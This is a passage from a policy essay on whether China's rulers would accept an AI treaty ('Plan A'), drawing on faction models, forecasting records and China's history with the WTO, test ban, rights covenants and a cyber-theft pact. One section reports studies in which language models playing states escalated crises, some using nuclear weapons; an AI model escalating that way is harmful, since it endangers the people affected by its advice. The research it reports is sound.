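The example assumes that the commanders act as a bloc, which is hard for outsiders to establish. In *Factions in Nondemocracies*, Francois, Trebbi and Xiao (2023) developed a way to test whether a group of Chinese politicians helps its own members. The figures below come from their 2020 working paper.

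The study combines a database of 1,968 Central Committee members since 1921 with an online collection of more than 5,000 biographies. It concentrates on the committees chosen between 1977 and 2012 and covers four groups. Members of the Youth League group held senior posts in the party's youth organisation, and their best-known patron was Hu Jintao, Xi's predecessor. Members of the Shanghai group had worked in that city's government or party, and their patron was Jiang Zemin, who led the party before Hu. The other two groups are career soldiers and "princelings", who come from prominent political families.

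In the model, a post falls vacant and politicians at every level decide how much support to give each candidate one level below. They consider how well a candidate would govern, and they favour candidates from their own faction. A number θ between 0 and 1 measures this loyalty. At 0, faction members give no weight to each other's success, and at 1, they value it as much as their own. The model adds up each candidate's support, giving more weight to senior politicians, and then adds some randomness. If two candidates have total support of 1 and 0, the one with more support wins about 73 percent of the time.

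Unchecked, loyalty would eventually let one faction take everything. In the model, rival factions prevent this because many institutions in China have two top posts, such as a province's party secretary and its governor. The two officials provide public services and take a private cut of each unit, which shrinks as they provide more. If *v* is the cut on the first unit, officials from rival factions provide *v*/3 each. Officials from the same faction hold back for each other's benefit and provide only *v*/(3 + θ) each. At a θ of 0.82, services fall by about a fifth. Everyone else loses, so they oppose giving both posts to the same faction.

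The data show such a pattern. Pairs in which both officials came from the Youth League made up 2.2 percent of the sample, whereas random matching would have produced 4.1 percent. Members of the Youth League and Shanghai groups were about 10 percentage points more likely to be promoted than unaffiliated politicians. When the top leader came from their own group, this advantage grew by 29 points for the Youth League and 11 for Shanghai.

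Francois and colleagues estimated θ at 0.82 for the Youth League and 0.85 for Shanghai. For the princelings, they could not distinguish it from zero. This fits with Xi's rise to the top in the same year that another princeling, Bo Xilai, was disgraced. Soldiers did not act as a cohesive faction either. If that is still true, a general who stood to lose from inspections might find other generals happy to take his job.

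Generals who don't cooperate on promotions may still cooperate on a treaty. Two of them can compete for the same command and agree completely that no American should enter it. A treaty that threatened the whole army could give it a shared purpose that doesn't appear in the promotion data.

In the same estimates, the leader accounts for 16.5 percent of the support that decides promotions, each of the other Standing Committee members for about 8 percent, and the rest of the Central Committee together for 27.5 percent. If these were votes on a treaty, the leader and four other Standing Committee members would have 48.5 percent, just short of a majority. However, the estimates are for promotions, mostly under leaders before Xi.

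### Whether Xi has outgrown the model

In *From Power Balance to Dominant Faction in Xi Jinping's China*, Choi, Givens and MacDonald (2021) think that factions no longer balance each other. They measured each faction's share of posts in the top four ranks, from the Standing Committee down to provincial governors. As a rough rule, they call a faction dominant if it has about twice as many posts as all its rivals combined, averaged across the ranks. They found a balance under Hu and a dominant faction under Xi. Xi's clients in the provinces also had better chances of promotion than Jiang's or Hu's had.

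Choi and colleagues suggest several reasons for the change, though they admit that their data show it more clearly than its causes. When Xi took over, only one of the seven members of the Standing Committee belonged to Hu's faction, whereas Hu had started with Jiang's people in five of the nine seats. With just two rival factions, the weaker one had nobody to ally with. The anti-corruption campaign then frightened anyone who might have resisted.

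Francois and colleagues simulated what would happen if the leader alone decided promotions. In the simulation, China's economic output was about 11 percent lower, mostly because officials from the same faction more often governed together without rivals to check them. The figure comes from their model and is not a forecast for Xi's China, but it suggests that a leader can become secure by accepting worse government.

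### What career records can show

Researchers use career records because the party publishes them and keeps nearly everything else secret. In *Getting Ahead in the Communist Party*, Shih, Adolph and Liu (2012) used the party's list of junior Central Committee members, which shows part of the ranking because it is ordered by the votes each member received. They found no evidence that officials from fast-growing provinces ranked higher at any congress since the economic reforms. Education, ties to top leaders and the revenue a province collected all mattered.

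This casts doubt on the idea that the party rewarded local officials for growth, which Gallagher and Hanson used to explain China's success. But *Are Factions Self-Enforcing Contracts* (2016) reviews the research and finds stronger evidence below the top that growth helps officials keep their posts or move up. If Xi promised to promote officials who comply with treaty inspections, a county official would therefore have more reason to believe him than a governor would.

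The same paper describes a faction as an exchange. Patrons help their clients win promotion and make money, and the clients implicitly agree to fight for their patrons in internal struggles. Career records are good evidence of the patrons' help, but the risk of a coup depends on whether the clients would actually fight, which is rarely tested.

Researchers also disagree about who belongs to which faction. Choi and colleagues mostly count officials as a leader's clients if they once worked with him. Francois and colleagues warn against relying on shared workplaces, because officials who hold the top two posts in the same place tend to come from different factions. But their own rule wrongly assigns Li Qiang, now the premier, to the Shanghai group because he ran the city from 2017 to 2022, although he owes his career to Xi.

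### The record of predictions

Outsiders could easily predict who would take the top two posts in 2012, because the party had signalled five years earlier that they would go to Xi and Li Keqiang. The other seats on the Standing Committee were harder to predict. Cheng Li, one of the best-known experts on Chinese factions, published an article that year about the battle for the top nine posts, but the party then cut the committee to seven. Many observers had expected Li Yuanchao and Wang Yang to join it, and neither did. Newspapers' predictions became more accurate in the last weeks, mostly because of leaks.

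Before the 2017 congress, Li predicted that Xi would have to give most of the seats on the next Politburo to the Youth League faction, to preserve the balance. A reviewer for ChinaFile doubted that the party had two clearly separate camps. Xi's allies got most of the seats. Choi and colleagues counted three of the Standing Committee's seven members in Xi's camp, two in the Youth League's, one in Shanghai's and one in no faction. Even afterwards, scholars disagreed about what this result meant, with one seeing a balance of power and another a victory for Xi.

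Francois and colleagues' model did better in the same year. They report an average error of 2.6 percentage points for each group at each level, which is sizeable given that three of the four groups usually had only 5 to 10 percent of the Central Committee. The model predicts how many seats a faction will get, but not who will fill them.

In 2022 most observers correctly expected Xi to stay and strengthen his position. But many also expected Wang Yang or Hu Chunhua, both from the Youth League, to become premier. Instead, Wang retired at 67, a year before the customary age, and Hu lost his seat on the Politburo. General Zhang Youxia stayed on the Politburo at 72. Analysts who relied on the retirement custom were wrong about both Wang and Zhang because Xi applied it only when it suited him.

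This record suggests that forecasters can predict fairly well whether Xi will still be in charge in 2029, but probably not which general will oppose a treaty or whether Xi will give way to him. Zhang's later fall is another reason for caution.

### Playing out the negotiations

Another way to study secret politics is to have people act it out. Intelligence Rising is a game in which players lead countries and companies racing to build very powerful AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Two teams play states, usually the United States and China, and two play technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses two policies and decides how to spend its research budget, and may keep either secret. A facilitator then decides what happens.

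Good outcomes almost always required cooperation, which was hard to achieve. Teams often made agreements and then deceived each other, and stealing AI models was one of the most common moves in the game. Companies usually sided with their home country. When one bloc was about to win, the losing bloc often attacked it. The facilitators came to think that an agreement has to assure both democratic and non-democratic governments that they will keep their autonomy. This supports the July objection to *AI 2040*, since China's rulers would want to know how a treaty would affect their own position.

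They also report that the Chinese team was usually more consistent and rational about reducing risks than the American one, which had to cope with elections. The game's design may have produced this result, because the Chinese government is a single team, typically of two or three people who want to win together. Players can lose an election, but no separate team represents the army or a rival faction, so no player has a reason to arrest the General Secretary.

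The players were mostly people interested in AI policy, and about half the games took place in Britain. The facilitators also designed the game, decided the results of players' moves and wrote the paper, and they had written records for only 17 of the 43 games. They discuss these biases. They also noticed that even Americans found it hard to switch between playing a Democratic and a Republican president. A British student's portrayal of Xi is probably much less accurate than an American's portrayal of a US president.

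A version with factions would be fairly easy to build. The Chinese team could include a leader, a general and a minister for industry, each with secret goals, and the general could try to overthrow the leader. If divided teams signed treaties much less often than unified ones, negotiators should worry more about struggles inside China's leadership. But the result would depend heavily on the goals the designers gave the players.

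### Language models as players

Language models are cheaper than students and can play thousands of games. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models play eight invented countries. All five tended to escalate conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Early in 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London set newer models against each other in 21 nuclear crises. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 percent of them. Both studies used a single AI to represent a whole country.

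*Human vs. Machine* (Max Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) came closer to modelling politics inside a government. It compared language models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models often made the same choices as the experts, though they could be more aggressive. When the models simulated a discussion within a team, the team members agreed with each other far too easily. Describing the players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference.

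The models that Lamparth's group tested could not distinguish a pacifist from a sociopath, so they are unlikely to capture the differences between Xi and a nervous general. Current models are far more capable and may produce more convincing arguments, but their information about Chinese politics comes largely from the same outside experts whose predictions failed in 2017 and 2022. If a hundred simulated Politburos reject Plan A, the result could reflect what Western analysts believe about the Politburo.

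The congress in late 2027 is a better test of the models than past congresses, because the models' training data includes the past results. Researchers could publish their models' predictions in advance, alongside those of human experts and of a simple rule such as "Xi's former colleagues get the vacant seats". If the models were no more accurate than the simple rule, there would be little reason to trust their predictions about a treaty.

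### Signs that would change the estimates

To use the leader-and-bloc model, an analyst could start with a guess for each number and say in advance what would change it. The signs in this table are untested suggestions.

| Quantity | Signs that it is higher | Signs that it is lower |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's gain from signing | The party tells its own officials to prepare for limits on AI, and China starts training inspectors | Officials mention AI risks only at international conferences |
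| His position without a treaty | Chinese chips catch up with American ones | Large protests break out over jobs lost to AI |
| Risk of overthrow if he signs | Generals with their own followers keep important commands for years | Xi's clients fill the empty seats on the military commission |
| The bloc's loss | The army builds large AI data centres of its own | The army rents computing power that civilian inspectors would see anyway |
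| Trust in side payments | Officials who gave up posts in earlier reforms keep their rank and pensions | The party prosecutes people to whom it had promised leniency |
| The bloc's cohesion | Officers rise and fall together with their patron | Officers give evidence against each other |

Some signs that Xi is at risk of overthrow are much more informative than others. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the risk is too high for Xi to sign a treaty. Xi then gives a vacant seat on the military commission to a popular general with no ties to him. If this had a 40 percent chance of happening when the risk is high and a 10 percent chance when it is low, the analyst should raise that estimate to 63 percent. Another purge would hardly change the estimate, because Xi might order one in either case.

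Signs that a leader is secure can also be hard to tell apart from signs that he is threatened. If Xi fills the commission with loyal men, he becomes harder to overthrow, but he may have done it because he had heard about a plot. An analyst should therefore watch what he does over the following year. A leader who had dealt with a real threat might begin to delegate again, while one who was still afraid would probably keep replacing his new appointees.

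## What did China's rulers do when earlier agreements touched their power?

Between 1996 and 2015, China's leaders signed several agreements that required powerful people in Beijing to give something up. None concerned AI, but their dates, votes and test records are firmer evidence than guesses about who is loyal to whom.

### Central issues and divided interests

Weiss and Wallace (2021), in *Domestic Politics, China's Rise, and the Future of the Liberal International Order*, ask how an authoritarian government chooses which international rules to accept. Their framework considers an issue's centrality, meaning how much it matters to the Communist Party's survival at home, and its heterogeneity, meaning how far domestic interests disagree about it. Foreign pressure is unlikely to succeed on a central issue. When domestic interests are divided, foreigners may find allies inside China, but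 groups that stand to lose can also undermine the government's promises.

Climate change is one example. At the Copenhagen summit in 2009, China's negotiators resisted binding limits on emissions. Then several winters of heavy smog angered people in the big cities. In November 2014 Xi announced alongside President Obama that China's emissions would peak around 2030. Coal provinces and steelmakers still disliked limits, but air pollution had become a problem for the party itself.

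Applied to AI, the framework predicts a different outcome for each part of a treaty. Human control of nuclear weapons threatens nobody in Beijing, so agreement should be easy, as it was in 2024. Censorship and police surveillance are central to the party's rule, and no senior official is known to oppose them, so the party would probably refuse any clause that weakens them. Chips and data centres matter to many agencies that want different things, which suggests long bargaining and patchy compliance.

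A ceiling on AI capabilities is harder to classify. If China's leaders see AI mainly as a tool for factories, a ceiling on superintelligence is a side issue, and foreigners might talk them into it. If they came to believe that superintelligence would decide who rules China, no issue would be more central. The case for Plan A depends on them believing this, but according to the framework, that belief would also make them hardest to push.

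But an issue's importance to the party can be a reason to accept an agreement or to reject one. Economic growth has been central to the party's survival since the 1980s, and the party accepted a great deal of foreign interference to get more growth.

### Trade and the protected ministries

China applied to rejoin the world trading system in 1986 and entered the World Trade Organization (WTO), which sets and enforces trade rules, in December 2001. Its exports rose from $266 billion that year to about $1.2 trillion in 2007. But the ministries that ran protected industries and the state firms under them stood to lose. After the Asian financial crisis of 1997, several of them wanted to delay entry, and coordinating the ministries became so difficult that only the top leaders could break the deadlock.

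Premier Zhu Rongji had weakened many of these opponents before the final round. In 1998 he reduced nine industrial ministries to bureaus under a single economic commission. In April 1999 he flew to Washington with China's most generous offer yet. President Clinton turned it down, and American officials published a list of the concessions, so Zhu's critics could read what he had offered without getting a deal. A month later American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

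According to *China and the WTO* (Fewsmith 1999), these two events turned a bureaucratic quarrel into a fight among the elite. Zhu took most of the public criticism, but nationalists also accused President Jiang Zemin of "selling out the country". The two men persisted and signed an agreement with the United States that November. A Chinese leader who offered to admit AI inspectors would run a similar risk, because if the United States refused, he would be blamed for the offer and have no treaty to justify it.

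Jiang and Zhu wanted more from WTO membership than exports. Tan, in *How the WTO Changed China*, reports that they expected membership to force through reforms at home, and that state media promised it would expose inefficient state firms to competition. In testimony published on openparliament.ca, a witness before a Canadian parliamentary committee described the foreign commitments as "cover" that Zhu used against strong domestic opposition. The German chancellor in Putnam's account had used foreign demands in the same way.

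The fate of Zhu's other plans lends this some support. Zweig found that two and a half years after Zhu took office, much of his programme had stalled while WTO entry was going ahead. Foreign commitments may have advanced reforms that Zhu could not win through persuasion at home. Or Jiang may simply have backed WTO entry more firmly than the rest of the programme.

Many of the losses fell on people who had no say. Brookings' *Zhu Rongji's Promise* counts almost 4 million jobs cut on the state railways and 250,000 at the four largest state banks. It links much of Zhu's streamlining of the economy to China's coming WTO membership.

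China kept the simplest promises best. It cut its average tariff from 15.3 percent in 2001 to 9.8 percent by 2010, and when it lost disputes at the WTO, it usually changed the offending rule, at least on paper. It moved much more slowly where a promise threatened a state monopoly. It had agreed to let foreign companies process bank-card payments by the end of 2006. A WTO panel ruled against China in 2012, but American Express did not get its licence until June 2020, by which time most Chinese shoppers were paying with their phones through Alipay or WeChat. Foreign companies also gained the right to own up to 49 percent of a mobile phone operator, but none ever became a serious competitor.

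The party kept the firms that matter most to its control, including the big banks, the energy companies and the telephone networks. In 2003 it put nearly 200 of the largest state firms under one new agency. In Acemoglu and Robinson's terms, the rulers expected to stay in power and take their share of the growth, so they had little reason to block it. The WTO case shows that they will let ministries and managers lose, but it is much weaker evidence of what they do when the party itself might lose.

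### The nuclear test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions. It is a closer parallel to an AI treaty because the losers were officers and weapons scientists, and it froze a race in which China was behind. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) reports more than 2,000 nuclear explosions before the treaty, over half of them American. China had carried out 45.

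Gill and Medeiros, in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*, reconstructed the argument in Beijing over a nuclear test ban, partly from interviews. The army and the nuclear weapons laboratories did not oppose a ban in principle, but said that China was "not technically ready". They worried that the United States could keep its warheads reliable without tests, using expensive computer simulations and laboratory work, and that it might one day build missile defences that could stop China's small arsenal. The foreign ministry answered that China's standing as a responsible power was at stake, and that a peaceful world would help its economy. Views did not always follow institutional lines. A former foreign minister called the American demand for a total ban "unreasonable", while in 1994 an army officer who worked on arms control had described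 a ban as inevitable.

The leaders sided with the foreign ministry, but they gave the weapons scientists time to test first. In October 1993 China promised to help conclude a treaty by 1996, which gave the laboratories a deadline. They carried out six tests in the 25 months to July 1996, about twice their usual pace. Meanwhile Chinese diplomats held up the talks by demanding an exception for peaceful nuclear explosions and contesting the inspection rules. In June 1996 China announced that it would stop after one more test, and soon afterwards it dropped its main objections. When the government declared its moratorium that July, it thanked the scientists and soldiers at length for their "indelible historical feats".

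The praise required no sacrifice, but the extra tests were real compensation for the scientists. This compensation was unusually credible because they received it before China signed and didn't have to trust a promise. They had complained that they were not ready, and the six tests partly fixed that.

### Reputation or readiness

Johnston argues in *Social States* that states sometimes cooperate against their material interests because other states' praise and disapproval affect them. China's signing of the test ban is one of his main cases. China had called for nuclear disarmament for decades and claimed to speak for developing countries, nearly all of which wanted the treaty. After France's last test in January 1996, China was the only country still testing. Japan had frozen its grants to China in 1995, and protesters had gathered at Chinese embassies in Central Asia.

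The timing fits this explanation, and the July 1996 announcement mentioned the appeals of countries without nuclear weapons. But the leaders put up with two years of condemnation to finish their tests, so they did not put reputation above everything else. Gill and Medeiros also note that Chinese officials justified the decision in terms of the national interest, and suggest that China's warheads may have been more advanced than foreigners thought. In 1999 the Chinese government said it had mastered the design of miniature warheads in the 1970s and 1980s. If that is true, the army gave up less under the ban than it had claimed.

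Both explanations probably apply, with concern for its reputation tipping China's decision after the tests had made giving up testing less of a sacrifice. China was isolated in 1996 because the other four recognised nuclear powers had already stopped testing. No similar informal moratorium exists on training large models, so an AI treaty would have to create comparable pressure from scratch. It would be hard to shame Beijing into accepting a limit on AI development while American companies were still racing ahead.

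### What China has done with the test ban

China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty on the first day, 24 September 1996. In *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2010), the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs promised to "continue to promote the ratification", but sixteen years later the legislature has still not approved the treaty. The US Senate rejected it in 1999 and the United States still has not ratified it, which gives Beijing a convenient reason to wait.

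China has accepted a good deal under the test ban treaty without ratifying it. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026), China has kept its moratorium on nuclear tests and has been the second-largest contributor to the test ban treaty's budget since 2020. It agreed to host a laboratory and eleven monitoring stations, which detect explosions or sample the air for radioactive particles. Six of the stations were fully certified by April 2026. Beijing had a certified air-sampling station, but almost thirty years after China signed the treaty, officials were still choosing a site there for a station that detects very low-frequency sound.

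China has not had to accept inspectors at Lop Nur, its old test site in the western desert. It fought hard over inspections during the treaty talks. China's ambassador, Sha Zukang, objected to a rule that let a country use its own intelligence, as well as data from the monitoring stations, to request an inspection, according to CAPSS (2026), an Indian think tank. China feared that the Americans would use satellite intelligence as an excuse to look around. It also wanted two thirds of the treaty's 51-member council to approve each inspection, but settled for 30 votes.

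The inspection rules have never applied, because the treaty is not in force. *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, a report from Stanford University's CISAC, says China also would not yield on requiring every country able to test a nuclear weapon to join before the treaty took effect. The final text requires 44 named countries to ratify, and nine have not. China may have insisted on this mainly to bind India, but the result also suits its army, which dislikes foreign inspections.

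In February 2026 the United States directly accused China of breaking the nuclear test ban by setting off a small explosion at Lop Nur on 22 June 2020 (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*). It said China had hidden the test by decoupling, which means exploding the device in a large cavity to muffle the shock. The treaty organisation's network recorded two tiny tremors that day, twelve seconds apart. The organisation's head said the network can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and that these tremors were far weaker (CTBTO, 2026). Decoupling in rock can make an explosion look 20 to 40 times smaller, so a blast of 400 tonnes could register as 10 to 20 tonnes. Norwegian seismologists could neither confirm nor refute the charge.

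China called the accusation a pretext for American tests, which President Trump had already threatened to resume. China's ambassador in Vienna said the treaty organisation had found nothing resembling a nuclear test (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). This went further than the organisation's own statement, which was that its data could not establish the cause. Inspectors at the site might have established it, but they have no right to visit until the treaty enters into force.

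China has probably kept its promise not to carry out large tests, which would be easy to detect, but outsiders can't tell whether it has kept its promise about very small ones. If the two governments signed an AI treaty and put off its inspections, outsiders might also be unable to tell whether either was hiding a data centre.

### Two covenants on human rights

The trade and nuclear agreements required particular groups below the leadership to give something up. Two United Nations human rights treaties come closer to testing whether the party will accept limits on its own rule.

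The covenant on economic, social and cultural rights covers work, health, schooling and housing. China signed it in October 1997, during Jiang's visit to the United States, and ratified it in 2001. Citizens stood to gain, and no powerful group had much to fear because governments only have to make progress as their resources allow. The exception was the clause that gives everyone the right to form and join a trade union of their choice. China declared that it would apply this clause only in line with its own laws, which allow a single union federation under party control. The party had seen Solidarity, an independent union founded in Poland in 1980, lead the country's government nine years later.

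The covenant on civil and political rights guarantees free speech, free association, fair trials and genuine elections. China signed it in October 1998 and has never ratified it. Eleven weeks after the signing, Chinese courts sentenced three founders of a new opposition party to between 11 and 13 years in prison.

Most citizens would gain from this covenant, but the ruling elite as a whole would lose. Individual members might feel differently after falling from power, and some generals Xi has purged would probably value a fair trial now. But nobody at the top can know in advance who will need one, and an official who argued for the covenant would invite questions about why.

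Under both covenants, committees of independent experts read each country's reports and publish criticism, but governments can ignore it, and neither covenant provides for inspectors. The party may therefore be reluctant because it fears its own citizens, since it can't be afraid of foreign enforcement. Communist Czechoslovakia ratified both covenants, and in 1977 a few hundred dissidents founded a movement, Charter 77, to demand that the government obey them. One of its founders, Václav Havel, became president in 1989. In 2013 more than a hundred Chinese scholars, lawyers and journalists petitioned the legislature to ratify the civil covenant, but it did not.

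Chinese officials have long said they are preparing the country's laws for ratification, and some laws have moved closer to the treaty's terms. China cut the number of crimes that carry the death penalty from 68 to 55 in 2011 and to 46 in 2015. In 2013 it abolished re-education through labour, under which police could lock people up for years without trial. None of these reforms let anyone organise against the party.

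China's failure to ratify the civil covenant is, by itself, weaker evidence than it seems that the party rejects treaties that threaten its rule. The United States did the reverse, ratifying the civil covenant in 1992 but never the economic one, which it signed in 1977, and few people think a right to housing would threaten the American government's survival. Suppose an analyst sees a 50 percent chance that the party will never ratify anything that threatens its rule, and thinks that otherwise it would have had a 40 percent chance of ratifying the civil covenant by now. The delay should then raise the analyst's first estimate only to about 63 percent.

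China accepted an entire covenant except for its clause on unions, the one right that could have produced a rival organisation, so it was judging rights by the threat they posed rather than by their subject. The civil covenant has applied to Hong Kong since British rule, and Beijing promised to keep it in force there after 1997. After huge protests in 2019, Beijing imposed a national security law under which courts have imprisoned much of the city's opposition. The UN committee that oversees the covenant called for the law's repeal in 2022, and the authorities passed a second security law in 2024. The covenant was legally in force throughout, but it offered little protection once Beijing felt threatened.

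### The promise to stop stealing trade secrets

In September 2015 Xi and Obama agreed in Washington that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for its own companies. It was a political understanding with no inspectors or penalties. It still allowed ordinary espionage, such as the recent hack that took the personnel files of more than 21 million people from an American government office.

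China gained a smooth state visit and avoided sanctions that American officials had threatened a few weeks earlier. The possible losers were hacking units in the army and the state security ministry, as well as Chinese firms that had profited from stolen designs. The United States had indicted five Chinese army officers for such thefts in 2014. Before his own trip, Xi sent Meng Jianzhu, the party's security chief, to Washington to settle the matter. Meng had authority over the police and spies who would have to obey the agreement.

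Early compliance appeared surprisingly good. The American security company FireEye studied 262 break-ins by suspected Chinese groups between 2013 and mid-2016 and found that their number fell steeply. Another company, CrowdStrike, detected attempts to break into American technology and drug companies as early as the day after the agreement, but the overall decline was clear enough that American officials mentioned it too.

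But the number of detected break-ins had begun to fall in mid-2014, more than a year before Xi made his promise. The indictments may have caused part of the fall. Xi was also reorganising the army, and some of its hackers had been selling their services on the side. At the end of 2015 he moved the army's cyber units into a new force under tighter control. Keeping the agreement therefore meant disciplining people he already wanted to discipline. This resembles the case in the earlier model where a treaty appeals to a leader because it weakens a troublesome bloc. FireEye also warned that the remaining hackers might have become more careful, in which case the count of detected break-ins exaggerates the decline.

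The agreement did not last. In November 2018 a senior official at the US National Security Agency said that China was violating it. The next month American prosecutors charged two hackers, alleging that they worked with the state security ministry and had stolen from technology companies in a dozen countries. Much of the work seems to have passed from soldiers to that ministry and its private contractors. Using contractors allows a government to say that it did not knowingly support a theft. Documents leaked in 2024 from one contractor, i-Soon, showed that it sold stolen data to police and security offices across China.

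By 2018 China and the United States were in a trade war, and China had less to gain from American goodwill. Its compliance may therefore have weakened because of deliberate cheating, because local offices acted on their own, or because the leadership thought the bargain was over. American officials mostly assumed deliberate cheating, but the evidence they published does not establish which explanation is correct.

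### The record side by side

The table treats the two covenants separately, because China did different things with them.

| Agreement | National gain | Who stood to lose | Who decided | What China signed | How it kept it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WTO, 2001 | Large rise in exports | Protected ministries, state firms and their workers | Jiang and Zhu, over strong opposition | A full, binding treaty | Well on tariffs, slowly where state monopolies were at risk |
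| Nuclear test ban, 1996 | Reputation and a calmer neighbourhood | Army and weapons laboratories | Top leaders, who backed the foreign ministry | A treaty it has not ratified | No confirmed violation, very small tests unverifiable |
| Economic and social covenant, 2001 | Better protection for citizens, reputation | Hardly anyone, once China had limited the union clause | Top leaders | A ratified treaty with a declaration on unions | No independent unions |
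| Civil and political covenant, 1998 | Freedom and fair trials for citizens | The ruling elite as a body | Top leaders | A treaty it has not ratified | Some legal reforms, no political opening |
| Cyber-theft, 2015 | No sanctions, better relations | Hacking units and firms that used stolen secrets | Xi, through his security chief | A political promise without inspections | Apparently well at first, poorly by 2018 |

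China's leaders were willing to disappoint powerful people below them over trade, nuclear tests and hacking. The army lost an argument about its own weapons in 1996, when it feared its commander much less than it does today. Judging by this record, a general's dislike of inspectors would not be enough to stop a treaty the leader wanted. The record is much less encouraging on how agreements are carried out where foreigners cannot see, because the people who lost the argument still have to do some of the work.

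### How far the record carries over

The table lists only agreements that China signed. China has never negotiated a limit on the size of its nuclear arsenal, and that refusal is a worrying precedent because such a limit would be much like an AI treaty. In the early 1980s it said it would consider talks once the Americans and Soviets had halved their own arsenals. By 1988, Gill and Medeiros note, it wanted "drastic" cuts instead. In April 2026 the foreign ministry still described three-way talks with the United States and Russia as neither fair nor realistic, because China's forces were "nowhere near" theirs.

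Kokotajlo expects the side that is behind to want a deal. China has been behind in nuclear weapons for sixty years, and it has used this as a reason to refuse deals. However, Plan A sets the same ceiling for both countries, whereas China feared that arms talks would hold it at a lower level. A small nuclear arsenal can also deter an attack, so being behind in nuclear weapons was less dangerous than being behind in AI might be. Still, Chinese diplomats have often argued that the strongest country should limit itself first, and they would probably argue this again.

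The Chemical Weapons Convention, which China ratified in 1997, brought foreign inspectors into sensitive buildings, unlike the agreements in the table. International inspectors have visited Chinese chemical plants hundreds of times since then, so the party does not refuse inspectors on principle. But the plants are mostly ordinary factories, and the inspectors look for a few listed chemicals, not at what else the army is doing. Inspecting a data centre that serves the army and the police would be much more like inspecting the nuclear test site at Lop Nur.

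China's promises about missile exports also suggest that it has sometimes kept the wording of a commitment while defeating its purpose. After promising in 1988 to stop selling Silkworm anti-ship missiles to Iran, it helped Iran build its own version. In the early 1990s it agreed to follow international guidelines on missile exports but did not accept the annex that listed the controlled parts. Gill and Medeiros describe how Chinese companies then sold Iran machine tools and guidance equipment. The companies had a strong financial motive, and Beijing supervised them less closely in those years. An AI treaty would need a long list of controlled chips, software and cloud services, and negotiations over that list could matter more than the signing of the treaty.

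Jiang's government made most of these decisions while it was trying to repair China's image after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, and it needed foreign markets and aid. Xi's China is richer and cares less about Western approval, so the reputational pressure Johnston describes should work less well on him. Xi also faces weaker opponents at home than Zhu did, so he has less need to use foreign commitments as political cover.

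The stakes were far lower in all of these earlier agreements. China could have resumed nuclear tests within a year or so, and it could raise tariffs or resume hacking even sooner. Under Plan A, it would let a rival disable the computing power that ran its economy. No Chinese government has agreed to anything like that, and the AI talks since 2024 have not come close to such a commitment.

These four cases, chosen because they seemed relevant, fit several explanations and can't show which is right. China's rulers may sign an agreement when the leader can shift the burden onto others. They may sign when it can't be enforced against them, which fits the test ban, the covenants and the cyber promise but not the WTO. Or they may sign when they need foreign goodwill and gradually abandon the agreement when they no longer do. China's response to Plan A would help distinguish between these explanations.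 A leader who wanted the inspectors to watch his generals might accept it, but one who signs only what foreigners can't enforce would refuse or ask for the inspections to start later.

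## Could a treaty be written that China's rulers would want?

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that negotiators could add concessions to Plan A or remove them until both sides found the deal acceptable, and that his group has no strong view on the final terms. He was thinking of concessions to China or to the United States. Someone drafting a treaty for China's rulers would also have to ask which of them each concession satisfies, since a term that pleases the industry ministry may do nothing for Xi. Even modest concessions could matter. In the invented example used earlier, raising the elite's chance of keeping power under the treaty from 40 to 50 percent lowered the risk of defeat at which it would sign from 37 to 21 percent.

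### Leaving AI at home to the party

The easiest concession to make would be a clause letting each government decide how people inside its borders may use AI. The treaty would then cover only the development of the most powerful models, not censorship, police cameras or rules for chatbots. Xi, the security services and the internet regulator would all want this. Singer, in *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire*, warns that Beijing's drive to put AI into every part of society could bring unrest as well as growth. If the party expects unrest, it will not agree to give up the tools it would use to deal with it.

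The clause would add little to the risk of losing control of AI, because a censored chatbot is no more likely to escape human control than an uncensored one. But it would make verification harder, because inspectors who aren't allowed to see what a data centre does for the police can't easily tell whether it is also training a forbidden model. They would need equipment that distinguishes the two without revealing anything else. Friedman points out that, by the AI Futures Project's own assessment, many of the systems needed for verification don't exist yet.

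Washington could probably accept the clause, since Plan A already leaves each country to regulate its own companies. Some members of Congress would object to a treaty that didn't address repression, but the Senate approved nuclear treaties with the Soviet Union that didn't address it either.

A comparison of the two countries' policies suggests that such a treaty could still cover a lot. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 44 documents by American and Chinese governments and companies line by line. It found at least moderate overlap on every major risk it tracked except privacy, where the overlap was weak. The documents were collected in April 2024, and one of the most important American ones was an order by President Biden that Trump has since cancelled. The overlap can also be shallow. It was strong on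 transparency, for example, but in these documents transparency means telling users how a system works, which is much easier for the party to accept than telling the Americans.

### Filtering the research

A filtered version of Plan A's research transparency would let AI companies withhold some of their work, such as methods that make training cheaper, while still publishing safety tests and the values they train into their AIs. The army's laboratories would like a filter, and so would companies on both sides that want to keep trade secrets.

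The filter might make the treaty less attractive to China as a whole. Kokotajlo calls the published research "a serious concession to China". If the filter removed the most useful methods, China's generals would have less to fear from the treaty, but its AI companies would gain less from it. Removing those methods would also make the treaty easier to sell in Washington, where Friedman expects access to American algorithms to be among the hardest terms to accept.

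Limiting transparency could make AI development much less safe. Kokotajlo ranks transparency second among the plan's principles, after avoiding an intelligence explosion, because it lets outside scientists notice dangerous practices. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement wanted to confine advanced research to people with security clearances and to keep Chinese officials and researchers in American laboratories at all times, and Americans in Chinese ones. Another reader replied that if someone then discovered a very efficient way to build superintelligence, both governments would know it and each could use it in secret.

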